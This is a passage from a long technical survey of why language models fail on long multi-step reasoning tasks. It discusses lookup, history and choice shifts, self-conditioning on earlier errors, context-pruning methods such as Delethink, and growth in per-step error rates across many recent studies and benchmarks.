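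The chains are more revealing. Each node leads to only one other, so there is no choice to make, yet the models still failed on long chains when the pairs were shuffled. When the pairs appeared in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect. This shows that writing a long answer wasn't the obstacle, though not that the models can reason reliably for hundreds of steps, since a model can solve an ordered chain just by copying it. With shuffled pairs, the model also has to find the next pair, so the failure on chains is probably a lookup failure.

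It is harder to tell how much the number of possible first moves contributes. More branches make the collapse come earlier, but they also give the model a longer list of pairs to search. Each graph has at least as many nodes as the number of branches times the lookahead, plus one. At a lookahead of 100, that means at least 201 nodes with two branches and 1,601 with sixteen.

The reasoning models weren't running out of space either, since they rarely reached their length limits. Beyond a certain lookahead, they wrote less as the problems got harder. The researchers read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 40 failed problems with lookaheads of at least 300. In half, the model had answered that there was no path, and in the other half it had given a wrong one.

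| Error in the reasoning | "No path" (20 cases) | Wrong path (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a needed edge partway | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked an edge at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

Eleven of the wrong paths combined an overlooked edge with an invented one. In one case R1 checked for the pair (860, 227) and wrote that it was not listed, although it was. After such a slip, R1 usually explored the wrong branch correctly, a pattern similar to the propagated errors that Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication. All 40 problems were lists of pairs, so we can only infer that the same slips explain the failures in prose. They do match the error in the coin puzzle, where the model also misread which entry came next.

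### How deep are real proofs?

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tried to measure how often real problems reach these depths. In several large public graphs, including one built from the knowledge base Wikidata, they treated pairs of nodes as possible questions and measured the lookahead of each. In the Wikidata graph, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. They conclude that most real problems are within the models' reach and that the models fail beyond the complexity typical of their training data. The first conclusion assumes that people's questions resemble random pairs of nodes, which is doubtful. The second uses the public graphs as a stand-in for the models' training data, which the researchers acknowledge they could not access.

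In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32. The models failed on prose deductions at lookaheads of 16 and 32. Taken at face value, this match would put about half of the collection at or beyond the point where the models begin to fail.

But counting the lines of a proof doesn't measure lookahead, which is how much search it takes to choose the next step. A 50-line calculation needs almost no search if each line follows obviously from the one before, and by the researchers' own definition a 50-step chain has a lookahead of 1. Conversely, a three-line proof may depend on a trick that took weeks to find. Lines also vary in how many deductions they contain, from none to several.

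Rameshkumar and colleagues give a reason for treating the two as analogous. In a rich enough formal system, infinitely many deductions are possible at almost every point. From x = y, for example, it follows that xz = yz for any z. Some useless line of reasoning will almost always continue for as long as the proof does, so a blind search can't rule out the wrong branches before it reaches the goal. On this view, the lookahead equals the length of the proof.

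This argument would rule out a two-line proof as much as a 32-line one. If there are infinitely many possible first steps, a search that tries all of them never finishes even its first round. Any human or machine that does prove things must choose among steps in some better way, and the quality of that method will matter more than the number of lines. The percentiles describe the lengths of published proofs well enough, but they don't show where among those lengths the models' limit falls.

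The researchers also made one small change to each proof that altered its meaning, such as replacing "closed interval" with "open interval", and asked the models to find the faulty line. Accuracy dropped abruptly as the proofs got longer. This looks like the pattern in DeepRD, but the task is different because the model is given the complete proof and doesn't have to search for a way to the goal.

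The result is harder to interpret because accuracy also dropped abruptly with length in a control experiment, where the researchers left the proofs unaltered and the right answer was "no error". Some of the models' objections may have been correct, since the collection is noisy. But false alarms accumulate with length even if every line is equally easy to check. If a model wrongly objects to 2% of lines, it will pass 82% of sound ten-line proofs and only 36% of sound fifty-line proofs. The test therefore shows that these models were unreliable at checking long proofs, but not that the long proofs contained unfamiliar steps.

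### Many rules and many missing steps

The more recent *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests models up to Google's Gemini 3 and measures the depth and breadth of a search separately. In one task, the model has to fill a gap in a proof. Depth is measured by the size of the gap, and breadth by the size of the theory (the set of rules the model can use). The proofs use a light formal notation, so they are somewhere between DeepRD's lists and ordinary prose.

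Performance dropped sharply on harder problems, even for the strongest models. Some models could fill a fairly large gap when the theory had few rules, or a small gap when it had many, but they failed almost completely when both the gap and the theory were large. If their only trouble were long reasoning, they should also have failed on large gaps with few rules, and if it were finding a rule in a long list, they should also have failed on small gaps in large theories.

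The combination suggests that choosing among steps matters too, because each missing step multiplies the number of possible routes. With 5 usable rules at every point, a gap of three steps allows 125 sequences. With 20 rules and six steps, there are 64 million. The larger search could be a choice shift if the models had trained mostly on small ones, but it would be difficult even for a model trained on many of that size.

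## Is the step itself unfamiliar, or only the text before it?

By the hundredth step of a problem, a model is reading ninety-nine steps that it wrote itself. In the coin puzzle and most of the other experiments so far, longer problems also gave the model more to search, so it is hard to tell how much harm those earlier steps did. Isolating history shift requires a task in which every step has the same form and the list to search doesn't grow.

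### One word at a time

Sinha and colleagues built such a task. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. The model needs no outside knowledge because the prompt contains the dictionary, and it needs no planning because the words arrive in order.

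In the test, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters could write only the new total at each turn. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate could explain that result, but per-step accuracy also fell over later turns.

Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they did only one half of the step, either looking up words or adding two given numbers. When each turn supplied a number to add to the running total, without a lookup, accuracy declined slowly, but less than in the full task. The difficulty seems to come from keeping a total up to date while also looking up words.

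### Rewriting the model's past

The decline may happen because long text makes a model less reliable, whatever the text contains, or because the model's own mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history in the same format and chose what share of its totals was wrong. They then gave the model the next word and checked its answer.

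Suppose the researchers measure accuracy at turn 100, first with no errors in the history and then with errors in a quarter of the answers. The text is about equally long both times and the next step has the same form, so the difference in accuracy shows the effect of the errors, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. If accuracy still falls between turn 1 and turn 100 when the history has no errors, that loss must come from length or from something else that grows with it.

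Long histories and earlier errors both lowered accuracy, but only the effect of length shrank in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose.

The design doesn't hold everything else constant, because the total tends to move away from zero. After one turn it has at most two digits, but after 100 turns it is typically several hundred above or below zero. This slight shift in content may explain part of the loss after an error-free history. It doesn't explain self-conditioning well, because self-conditioning appears when histories of the same length are compared.

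Self-conditioning also differs from inheriting a wrong value. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number 400 records as it processed them. In 8,000 steps the model never miscounted. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. These were propagation errors, like those in long multiplication, so per-step accuracy did not fall. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps.

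Lookup shift is easy to mistake for history shift, as the same experiment shows. The model also had to flag any record code it had seen before, and its error rate on this rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 per 1,000 in the second. But it missed codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often in the second half than in the first. The extra errors were missed codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the task, and false alarms, which became common as the number of codes to remember grew.

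### What is unfamiliar about a mistake?

One explanation of self-conditioning is *exposure bias*, an old idea in machine learning. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the true text before it, but in use it has to predict from text it wrote itself. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a remedy. At each position in training, the model is randomly given either the true previous token or its own prediction, and its own predictions become more frequent as training proceeds. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) points out that a system trained to imitate an expert has the same problem once it strays from what the expert did.

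The problem is current because many small reasoning models learn by *distillation*, which means training on solutions written by a stronger "teacher" model. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a distilled "student" model's predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the teacher's. The two grew further apart as the reasoning got longer. This fits exposure bias, but two sound solutions to a problem will usually have different next words, so the growing gap doesn't show by itself that the student's steps got worse.

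Teaching the student on its own attempts creates a second mismatch, because the teacher must comment on the kind of flawed reasoning it would not write. Wang and colleagues found that the teacher's feedback mostly discouraged what the student had done without pointing to anything better. Their method lets the student stray a little, but if it strays too far, the method goes back to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there. This raised average reasoning scores by about 3%.

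Sinha and colleagues suggest a different explanation of self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums will probably contain more of them. On this account, the model makes more errors because it continues the pattern in the history, not because the history is strange enough to confuse it. This would explain why larger models, which are better at picking up patterns from context, still self-condition.

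Some evidence from other tasks favors this account. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong solution to a puzzle in which four numbers must combine to make 24. The models' new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. If the wrong solution had merely disrupted the models' reasoning, their errors should have been more varied.

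On both accounts, the training data may include plenty of bad arithmetic but probably has few texts in which a right answer follows a run of wrong ones. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, supplied such examples by inserting errors into the prompts during reinforcement learning. Models trained this way did 43% to 60% better after misleading histories than models given the same kind of training without inserted errors. It is therefore useful to treat self-conditioning as a history shift, even if the errors themselves are familiar.

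### Does thinking first solve it?

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Alternatively, the model may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes its thinking from the previous one. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If the models worked out the total from the words alone, they avoided the bad history by taking a different, longer step.

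A further test doesn't settle which explanation is right. Gemma3 models that wrote out a chain of thought still self-conditioned, but they differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in both respects. They had not had the same training to think before answering, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. The researchers had to keep it there because the models stopped reasoning when it was removed.

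The results from *Pigeonholing* count against the idea that reinforcement learning is enough. Nam and colleagues' models still repeated mistakes after ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, although the models were small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

Cheng and colleagues show more directly that thinking gives only partial protection. They tested 11 reasoning models on problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, with and without a wrong draft solution in the prompt. They asked the models to check the draft before writing their own solution. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, a single wrong draft lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's accuracy fell less, from 88% to 82%, as did Gemini 3 Pro's, from 94% to 90%. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their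 accuracy.

The errors in the running-total task are bare numbers from earlier turns, while those in the draft experiment are part of a whole argument about the problem the model has to solve. The draft experiment is closer to what happens midway through a long proof, where a failed attempt and its reasoning remain in the text. So the result on Qwen3 doesn't show that a reasoning model is immune to mistakes within a single chain of thought.

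Still, thinking greatly extends what models can do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. A transformer can in theory add many numbers in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with multiplication of chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably does have to be done one step at a time. Reasoning again helped substantially.

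Prompting models to verify the previous total at every turn worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of room for text and collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking.

### Less artificial tasks

A running total has one correct sequence of values, whereas an agent that shops online can often succeed in several ways and can undo some mistakes. To see whether self-conditioning matters in such tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs from three benchmarks. They looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or relied on a wrong account of its progress.

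| Benchmark | What the agent does | Failures resembling self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | carries out household tasks in a text-based world | about 48% |
| WebShop | finds and buys products on a simulated shopping site | about 33% |
| GAIA | answers questions that require research and tools | about 20% |

These estimates are rough because, as the researchers acknowledge, whether a step in such a task is correct is often a matter of judgment. Repetition is also weak evidence of self-conditioning. An agent that misunderstands a shop's search box will keep entering the same bad query even if its earlier queries don't influence it. To tell the difference, one would have to change the history and rerun the agent, as in the running-total task.

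In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a math problem. For five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, they replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, they also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so it came mostly from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the text.

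The average effect is small, but a few replies are influential. The researchers picked 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. This figure somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers tried several replacements per conversation and some results would have improved just from running the model again. In a control on one model, Qwen3-14B, editing the history helped more than rerunning alone. These conversations contain only about six earlier replies each, so they provide little evidence about an agent's five-hundredth action.

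### Carrying less forward

If the history is the problem, an obvious fix is to delete it. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the longer it went before failing. This works because the last total contains everything the next step needs from the past. In most reasoning, the latest result doesn't contain all of that, so recent methods try to keep a short record of what matters.

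*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) introduced Delethink, a method in which a model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the system deletes everything except the original question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 or so. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to include the information required to continue in those last tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way to reason for up to 24,000 tokens matched or beat one trained with its full history. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, while the model with the full history levelled off near its training limit.

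*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) may give the cleanest demonstration of history shift. The prompt contains 64 unrelated three-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, so the last problem is no harder than the first and needs none of the earlier answers. A small reasoning model solved them in order, either with its full history or with its history cut every 2,048 tokens. After each cut, the model kept the question and at most 256 tokens of other text.

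| What the model kept after each cut | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The first 100 and last 156 tokens, as in Delethink | 70.7% |
| A summary by an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A summary by a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of its place in the list, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

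With its full history, the model solved fewer than 5% of the last few problems. Unanswered problems count as wrong, so the failures include both arithmetic errors and problems the model never reached. Either way, neither the size of the numbers nor the form of the problems can explain the low score. The other methods differ mostly in how well the model keeps track of where it is in the task. In one run, the untrained summarizer restated the current multiplication as if it were the whole task, and the model solved it and stopped.

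Cao and Xie trained their summarizer without correct answers, giving it a higher reward when the reasoning model made nearly the same predictions from the summary as from the full text. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, reasoning with the trained summaries was 10 percentage points more accurate than reasoning with the full history when both could use 128,000 tokens.

Methods like these address the part of history shift that comes from length, since the thousandth step has no more text before it than the tenth. They also remove past mistakes that the summary omits, but a wrong intermediate result in the summary will persist, like the wrong count in Serval's experiment.

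They help less with the other kinds of shift. The model has fewer of its own notes to search, but it still gets the full original question each time, so a fact among a thousand others in the question is as hard to find as before. They also don't make an unfamiliar lemma more familiar. Choosing among many routes may even get harder if the summary leaves out which ones have already failed. Aghajohari and colleagues found a related limit with crosswords, where the model has to remember every word it has filled in. Without special training, two larger models did about as well with Delethink as with their full history on 7 × 7 grids, but worse on 14 × 14 grids, whose contents could exceed what the model was allowed to keep.

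### When a step fails without any history

The extreme version of this approach gives the model only the current state and asks for one move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The system chose each move by a vote among several attempts and completed a million-step solution without a mistake.

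In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this success doesn't extend to every puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n pieces on each side, or 195 moves for n = 13. For each move, the prompt explained the best strategy and gave the model a correct current position, with no history of earlier moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but once n reached 12, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting couldn't correct those moves because the model kept making the same mistake.

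History shift can't explain these failures, because there was no history. The moves also aren't hard in themselves, since different models failed on largely different ones. Pushkin and Abbé don't trace the cause to training data, but if some positions were unfamiliar to a particular model, we would expect it to nearly always get some moves wrong that another model usually gets right.

Restoring a little context helped. When o4-mini had to write out eight moves instead of one, it did slightly worse on easy moves but better on the hardest, perhaps because a bad move soon led to a visible contradiction. LEAD, which combines overlapping predictions like these, solved 76% of the puzzles with n = 13, while the version with isolated moves failed beyond n = 11. GPT-5.2 also tended to get all eight moves right if its first was right. So a short, correct history can make the next step easier, and deleting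 the whole history removes that help along with the errors.

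## Do pretraining and training to reason remove the problem?

Many of the worst failures so far come from small transformers trained on only one task, or from larger models trained heavily on one rigid format. Ordinary language models are trained on many kinds of long lists, calculations and stories. They may have learned a general way of working through a sequence to its end, which would carry over to sequences longer than any they were trained on.

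### Fine-tuning compared with worked examples

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's LaMDA models for this ability on two tasks that require keeping track of a state. In *parity*, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and decides whether the number of ones is odd or even. In *variable assignment*, it reads a program that sets variables to true or false, then gives the value of the last one.

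The researchers first fine-tuned models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on short problems and had them answer directly. The models became nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, up to about 20 bits or 8 operations, but did much worse on longer problems, and model size made little difference.

In another version of the parity task, every string had 30 bits, and the training strings contained 10 to 20 ones. The model scored 100% inside this range and did no better than guessing outside it, although strings with fewer ones should be easier. It had apparently learned to count the ones all at once instead of updating a result bit by bit, which didn't work for counts it had never seen.

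Models fine-tuned to write down the result so far after every bit still failed on longer strings, even though only four different steps are possible, because the result is odd or even and the next bit is 0 or 1. They even made mistakes in the early steps of long strings, at positions they handled well in short ones. The rule for the fifth step is the same whatever the string's length, so per-step accuracy fell although the content of the steps stayed the same, much as it did in Zhao's experiment with longer lists.

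One possible reason was that each bit now lay at an unfamiliar distance from the step that used it, so the researchers padded the strings to keep this distance and the total length within the trained range. This helped, but much of the failure remained. They concluded that the main cause was the additional bits, among which the model could no longer pick out the right one. This makes the failure a nearly pure example of lookup shift.

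Worked examples in the prompt did better. The researchers retold parity as a story about people flipping a coin and showed a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model a few short solutions, without fine-tuning it. The model then did much better than chance on stories with up to 20 flips. Wei and colleagues had tested a similar puzzle with only up to four flips.

The two methods also worked well together. When the researchers fine-tuned the large model with worked examples in every prompt, its error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step. In models fine-tuned without such examples, the rate jumped once problems were longer than those in training.

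So pretraining can give a model a step that remains usable at new lengths. The layout of the stories probably helped, though. Each sentence was numbered, as in "(4) Then Williams flips", and the worked solutions repeated the numbers. Much like Xiao and Liu's markers, these numbers let the model identify exactly which sentence comes next.

The benefit also depended on what the model already knew. Adding worked examples to fine-tuning made little difference on variable assignment or on parity problems written in an artificial style, both of which the pretrained model handled poorly. Anil and colleagues suspect that a model can extend a skill it already has to longer problems, but that a skill learned through fine-tuning stays tied to the training lengths. LaMDA is long out of date, so the contrast between the methods matters more than the scores.

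In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer a clue to how pretraining might provide such skills. They trained transformers on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related one. The models could then often handle longer inputs in the first task too. This worked for arithmetic, changes to strings of letters, and mazes. The researchers saw similar effects in pretrained language models. Transfer tended to occur when the two tasks used the same attention heads.

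This makes a familiar step harder to define. A model that has never seen a twenty-step problem of a given kind may still have been trained on everything it needs in other kinds of text. Checking the longest problem of the same type in the training data is therefore not enough to tell whether a long problem involves a distribution shift.

### Answering at once or thinking first

Reasoning models receive a lot of additional training in producing long solutions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with other models on a problem that needs only one rule. The model receives a list of statements such as a₁ = a₂ and a₂ = a₃, and must determine whether two of the variables are equal. The depth of a question is the number of statements in the shortest chain connecting those two variables.

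With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking got about 4.4% of questions wrong at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 0.04% wrong at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. The researchers also varied the number of statements in the list and recorded each model's error rate at its worst setting.

| Model | Highest error rate with 144 variables |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking | over 90% |
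| Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers class as non-reasoning | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | about 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | about 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | about 1% |

Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives an error rate of 50%, so the 85% that the researchers describe as close to random is much worse than chance. Whenever a chain connects two variables, the right answer is yes, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must usually have answered no when it found no direct statement. The researchers prompted it for a yes or no, so it probably wrote little or no working. If so, its failure shows how badly models do when they have to skip the steps, and is little evidence about whether the steps themselves are unfamiliar. The same model with thinking switched on nearly always got the answer right.

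R1's small error rates are more informative about the steps. If every link in a chain carried the same risk of error, a rate of 0.04% at depth 3 would imply about 0.09% at depth 7. The actual rate at depth 7 was more than eight times that. A longer list to search can't easily explain this, because R1 did worst toward the sparse end of the range, where each variable has about one link on average and the list has only about 70 statements. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking did worst with about 360 statements.

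Chains are longest in sparse lists, where a wrong turn probably also takes longest to become apparent. R1 may therefore have trouble choosing which link to follow rather than following it. But the experiment doesn't measure accuracy at each step, and estimates of such low error rates are imprecise. With 200 variables, however, R1's error rate rose above 10% at the hardest settings, even when each prompt contained only one question.

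DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking made fewer errors when the researchers reworded the same problem as one about connected points in a graph. They had guessed that its training data contained more graph problems than abstract questions about equality. The result fits that guess, although the graph version may simply be easier to follow.

### When every step is easy

*LongCoT*, a benchmark released in 2026, tests chains much longer than seven links. It contains 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The problems are short to state, but solving one can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Frontier models can manage each step on its own, but at release GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of an easier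 set of 500. Both models are now about a year old, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

Scores this low can occur without unfamiliar steps, since even a small constant error rate adds up over hundreds of steps. The steps in *LongCoT* problems also depend on one another in a network, so the model has to plan an order and keep track of many results. We can't tell from a single score whether errors simply accumulated or whether there was a lookup, history or choice shift.

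The best-known dispute over such scores concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed to zero as puzzles grew larger. A reply by Alex Lawsen, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, objected that the models didn't have room to write out the 32,767 moves needed for the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks. It also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These flaws are serious but don't explain every failure. One model solved a 31-move tower but failed a solvable river crossing that needs only 11 moves. The Apple researchers suggested this may be because river crossings of that size are rare online. Later work partly supports both sides. The million-step run on the Towers of Hanoi shows that a model can make the individual moves, but Pushkin and Abbé found positions in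 Checkers Jumping where a reasoning model failed even when it had to write only one move.

### Does each step get riskier?

If long problems involved only familiar steps, per-step accuracy should not change much as problems get longer. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about this.

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that a constant rate describes most of their results well. They gave five models three kinds of problem with 5 to 50 steps. In the first, the model rotates and shifts the numbers in a three-by-three grid. In the second, it updates seven variables that each hold a digit. In both, the state stays the same size, so nothing grows the way a partial product does.

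The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy with the accuracy predicted by constant per-step rates. The researchers fitted rates of 98.7% for the variables and 92.9% for the grid.

| Steps | Variables, actual | Variables, predicted | Grid, actual | Grid, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 58% | 69% |
| 10 | 90% | 88% | 25% | 48% |
| 20 | 68% | 77% | 8% | 23% |
| 30 | 58% | 68% | 10% | 11% |
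| 40 | 58% | 59% | 8% | 5% |
| 50 | 55% | 52% | 10% | 3% |

Each actual figure comes from only 40 attempts, so gaps of about ten points mean little. The constant rate fits the results for the variables well, and there is no sign that the fiftieth step is harder than the fifth. It fits the grid results less well, because Claude's accuracy drops faster than predicted and then levels off at around 10%. This pattern doesn't look like steps getting riskier either, but a mixture of easy and hard problems could produce it even if the risk rose within each problem, as Zhao's proof shows.

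Answers that are correct by luck may also raise the end of the curve. Chapra and colleagues compared the models' working with the correct sequence of states and found that 14.5% of all correct answers followed at least one wrong step. For Claude on the grid, the figure was 21%. Per-step accuracy estimated from final answers will therefore be somewhat too high, especially on long problems, which few runs complete without a mistake.

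The models did much worse on the third task, in which ten agents form alliances and rivalries. After each new alliance or rivalry, the model has to work out everything that follows from it. Claude got 35% of the five-step problems right and at most 8% at any longer length, and more than half of its correct answers came after wrong steps. All five models typically made their first mistake by the third or fourth update.

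However, the steps in this task vary in how much work they take. If an ally's ally counts as an ally, one new alliance between two groups of five makes 25 pairs allies at once. The updates can get larger as the network grows, so this task is more like multiplying one whole partial product at a time than like column addition. Chapra and colleagues suspect a limit in the transformer's design. But labelling each agent's position in the prompt raised Claude's score on 15-step problems from 0 to 20%, though in only 20 attempts, which suggests that part of the difficulty was finding the right entry.

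*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides the opposing evidence. Its main task is to rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping adjacent items. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. GPT-4o solved 78% of problems at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and under 10% beyond depth 50. If the error rate per swap had stayed the same as at depth 10, GPT-4o would have solved 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50.

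The researchers therefore let the error rate grow with each step:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε₀ is the basic error rate, and γ/L is the amount by which it rises per step. For GPT-4o, they estimate 0.02 and 0.001, so the risk is 2.1% at the first step and 5% at the thirtieth. Adding up these risks, the chance of completing m steps without an error is at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

This falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 without the growing term. On 5,000 problems, a statistical test clearly favoured the version with the growing term over one with a constant rate. Across twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, accuracy crossed 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

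But Guo and colleagues inferred the error rates from the models' final success at each depth and didn't measure them step by step. The deepest problems also have to use longer lists, because a list of eight items is never more than 28 swaps away from the desired order. Longer lists have more items to keep track of and more possible swaps at every point. The growing term may partly reflect this rather than how late a step comes in the solution.

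Their explanation is that attention spreads more thinly as the text gets longer, which makes the current state of the list harder to retrieve. They measured such a spread in five open-weight models, but they calculated that it supplies only about 11% of the growth the explanation needs, and they did not measure the rest directly.

If distribution shift is why models fail on long problems, training on long problems should help. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 optimal solutions, and its accuracy at depths above 20 rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Giving it a larger share of hard problems didn't help much either. They conclude that the limit comes from the transformer's design and that more training can't fix it. This counts against the idea that unfamiliar steps alone explain the failures, but results from one small model and 5,000 examples are weak evidence that no amount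 of training would help.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The per-step rate looks most constant in the variables task, where the state never grows, and least constant where longer problems have longer lists. Sinha and colleagues' running-totals task is an exception, since per-step accuracy fell even though the dictionary had a fixed size. But that happened when the models couldn't think before answering, and their earlier mistakes caused much of the drop.

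The absolute numbers are out of date. Chapra and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and their newest models are from early 2025. Guo and colleagues tested some reasoning models, but only at medium effort, so they treat the measured horizons as lower bounds. A limit of 31 steps can't apply to all tasks that require exact tracking, since GPT-5 kept running totals over far more steps in Sinha and colleagues' test.

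Newer models still do worse when they write more steps. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer the best explanation for a set of facts. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it reasoned in two steps and 53.1% when it used eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. But the models decided how many steps to write, and they probably write more when a case is hard, so the extra steps may not have caused the errors. Too little reasoning can also hurt. Gemma-4-31B was right 18.4% of the time after one step and 78.6% after six.

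### Making the next length familiar

Another way to deal with unfamiliar lengths is to approach them gradually. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues start with a model that can add numbers of up to ten digits. Such a model usually gets somewhat longer sums right too, as Nye and colleagues' models did. The researchers have it solve slightly longer sums and then train it on its own answers. Those sums are now part of its training data, so it can try even longer ones. Repeating this took the model from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, with no sign that improvement was about to stop.

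The model can also learn its own mistakes. If 2% of the answers are wrong in one round, the next model may copy the errors and add new ones, until the answers are too poor to learn from. For harder tasks the researchers therefore filtered the answers. They discarded suspiciously short ones, which were often missing a digit or a step, and kept those on which several separately trained models agreed. In some cases filtering made performance on longer problems improve exponentially from round to round. Starting from a pretrained model also sped up the process on several tasks.

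Agreement between models is a good filter only if they make different mistakes. If they all make the same carrying mistake, the error passes every vote, as some errors did in Checkers Jumping, and enters the training data for the next round.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* gives some theoretical support. It analyses transformers trained on artificial problems in which each step applies an operation to the current state. How far such a model can go beyond its training lengths depends on how sharply its attention focuses on the right item, which depends on the mathematical structure of the operations. Where that structure allows only a limited extension, the paper proves that repeated self-training can gradually extend the range. The proof covers only these artificial tasks, so it doesn't guarantee the same for a large model that reasons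 in prose.

None of this shows that a model can handle steps unlike any it has seen. The method works because each round introduces only a little that is new, so the model never faces such steps. By the time it reaches 100-digit sums, it already handles 99-digit sums reliably. If a 100-digit sum had been the first problem outside its training range, it would almost certainly have failed.

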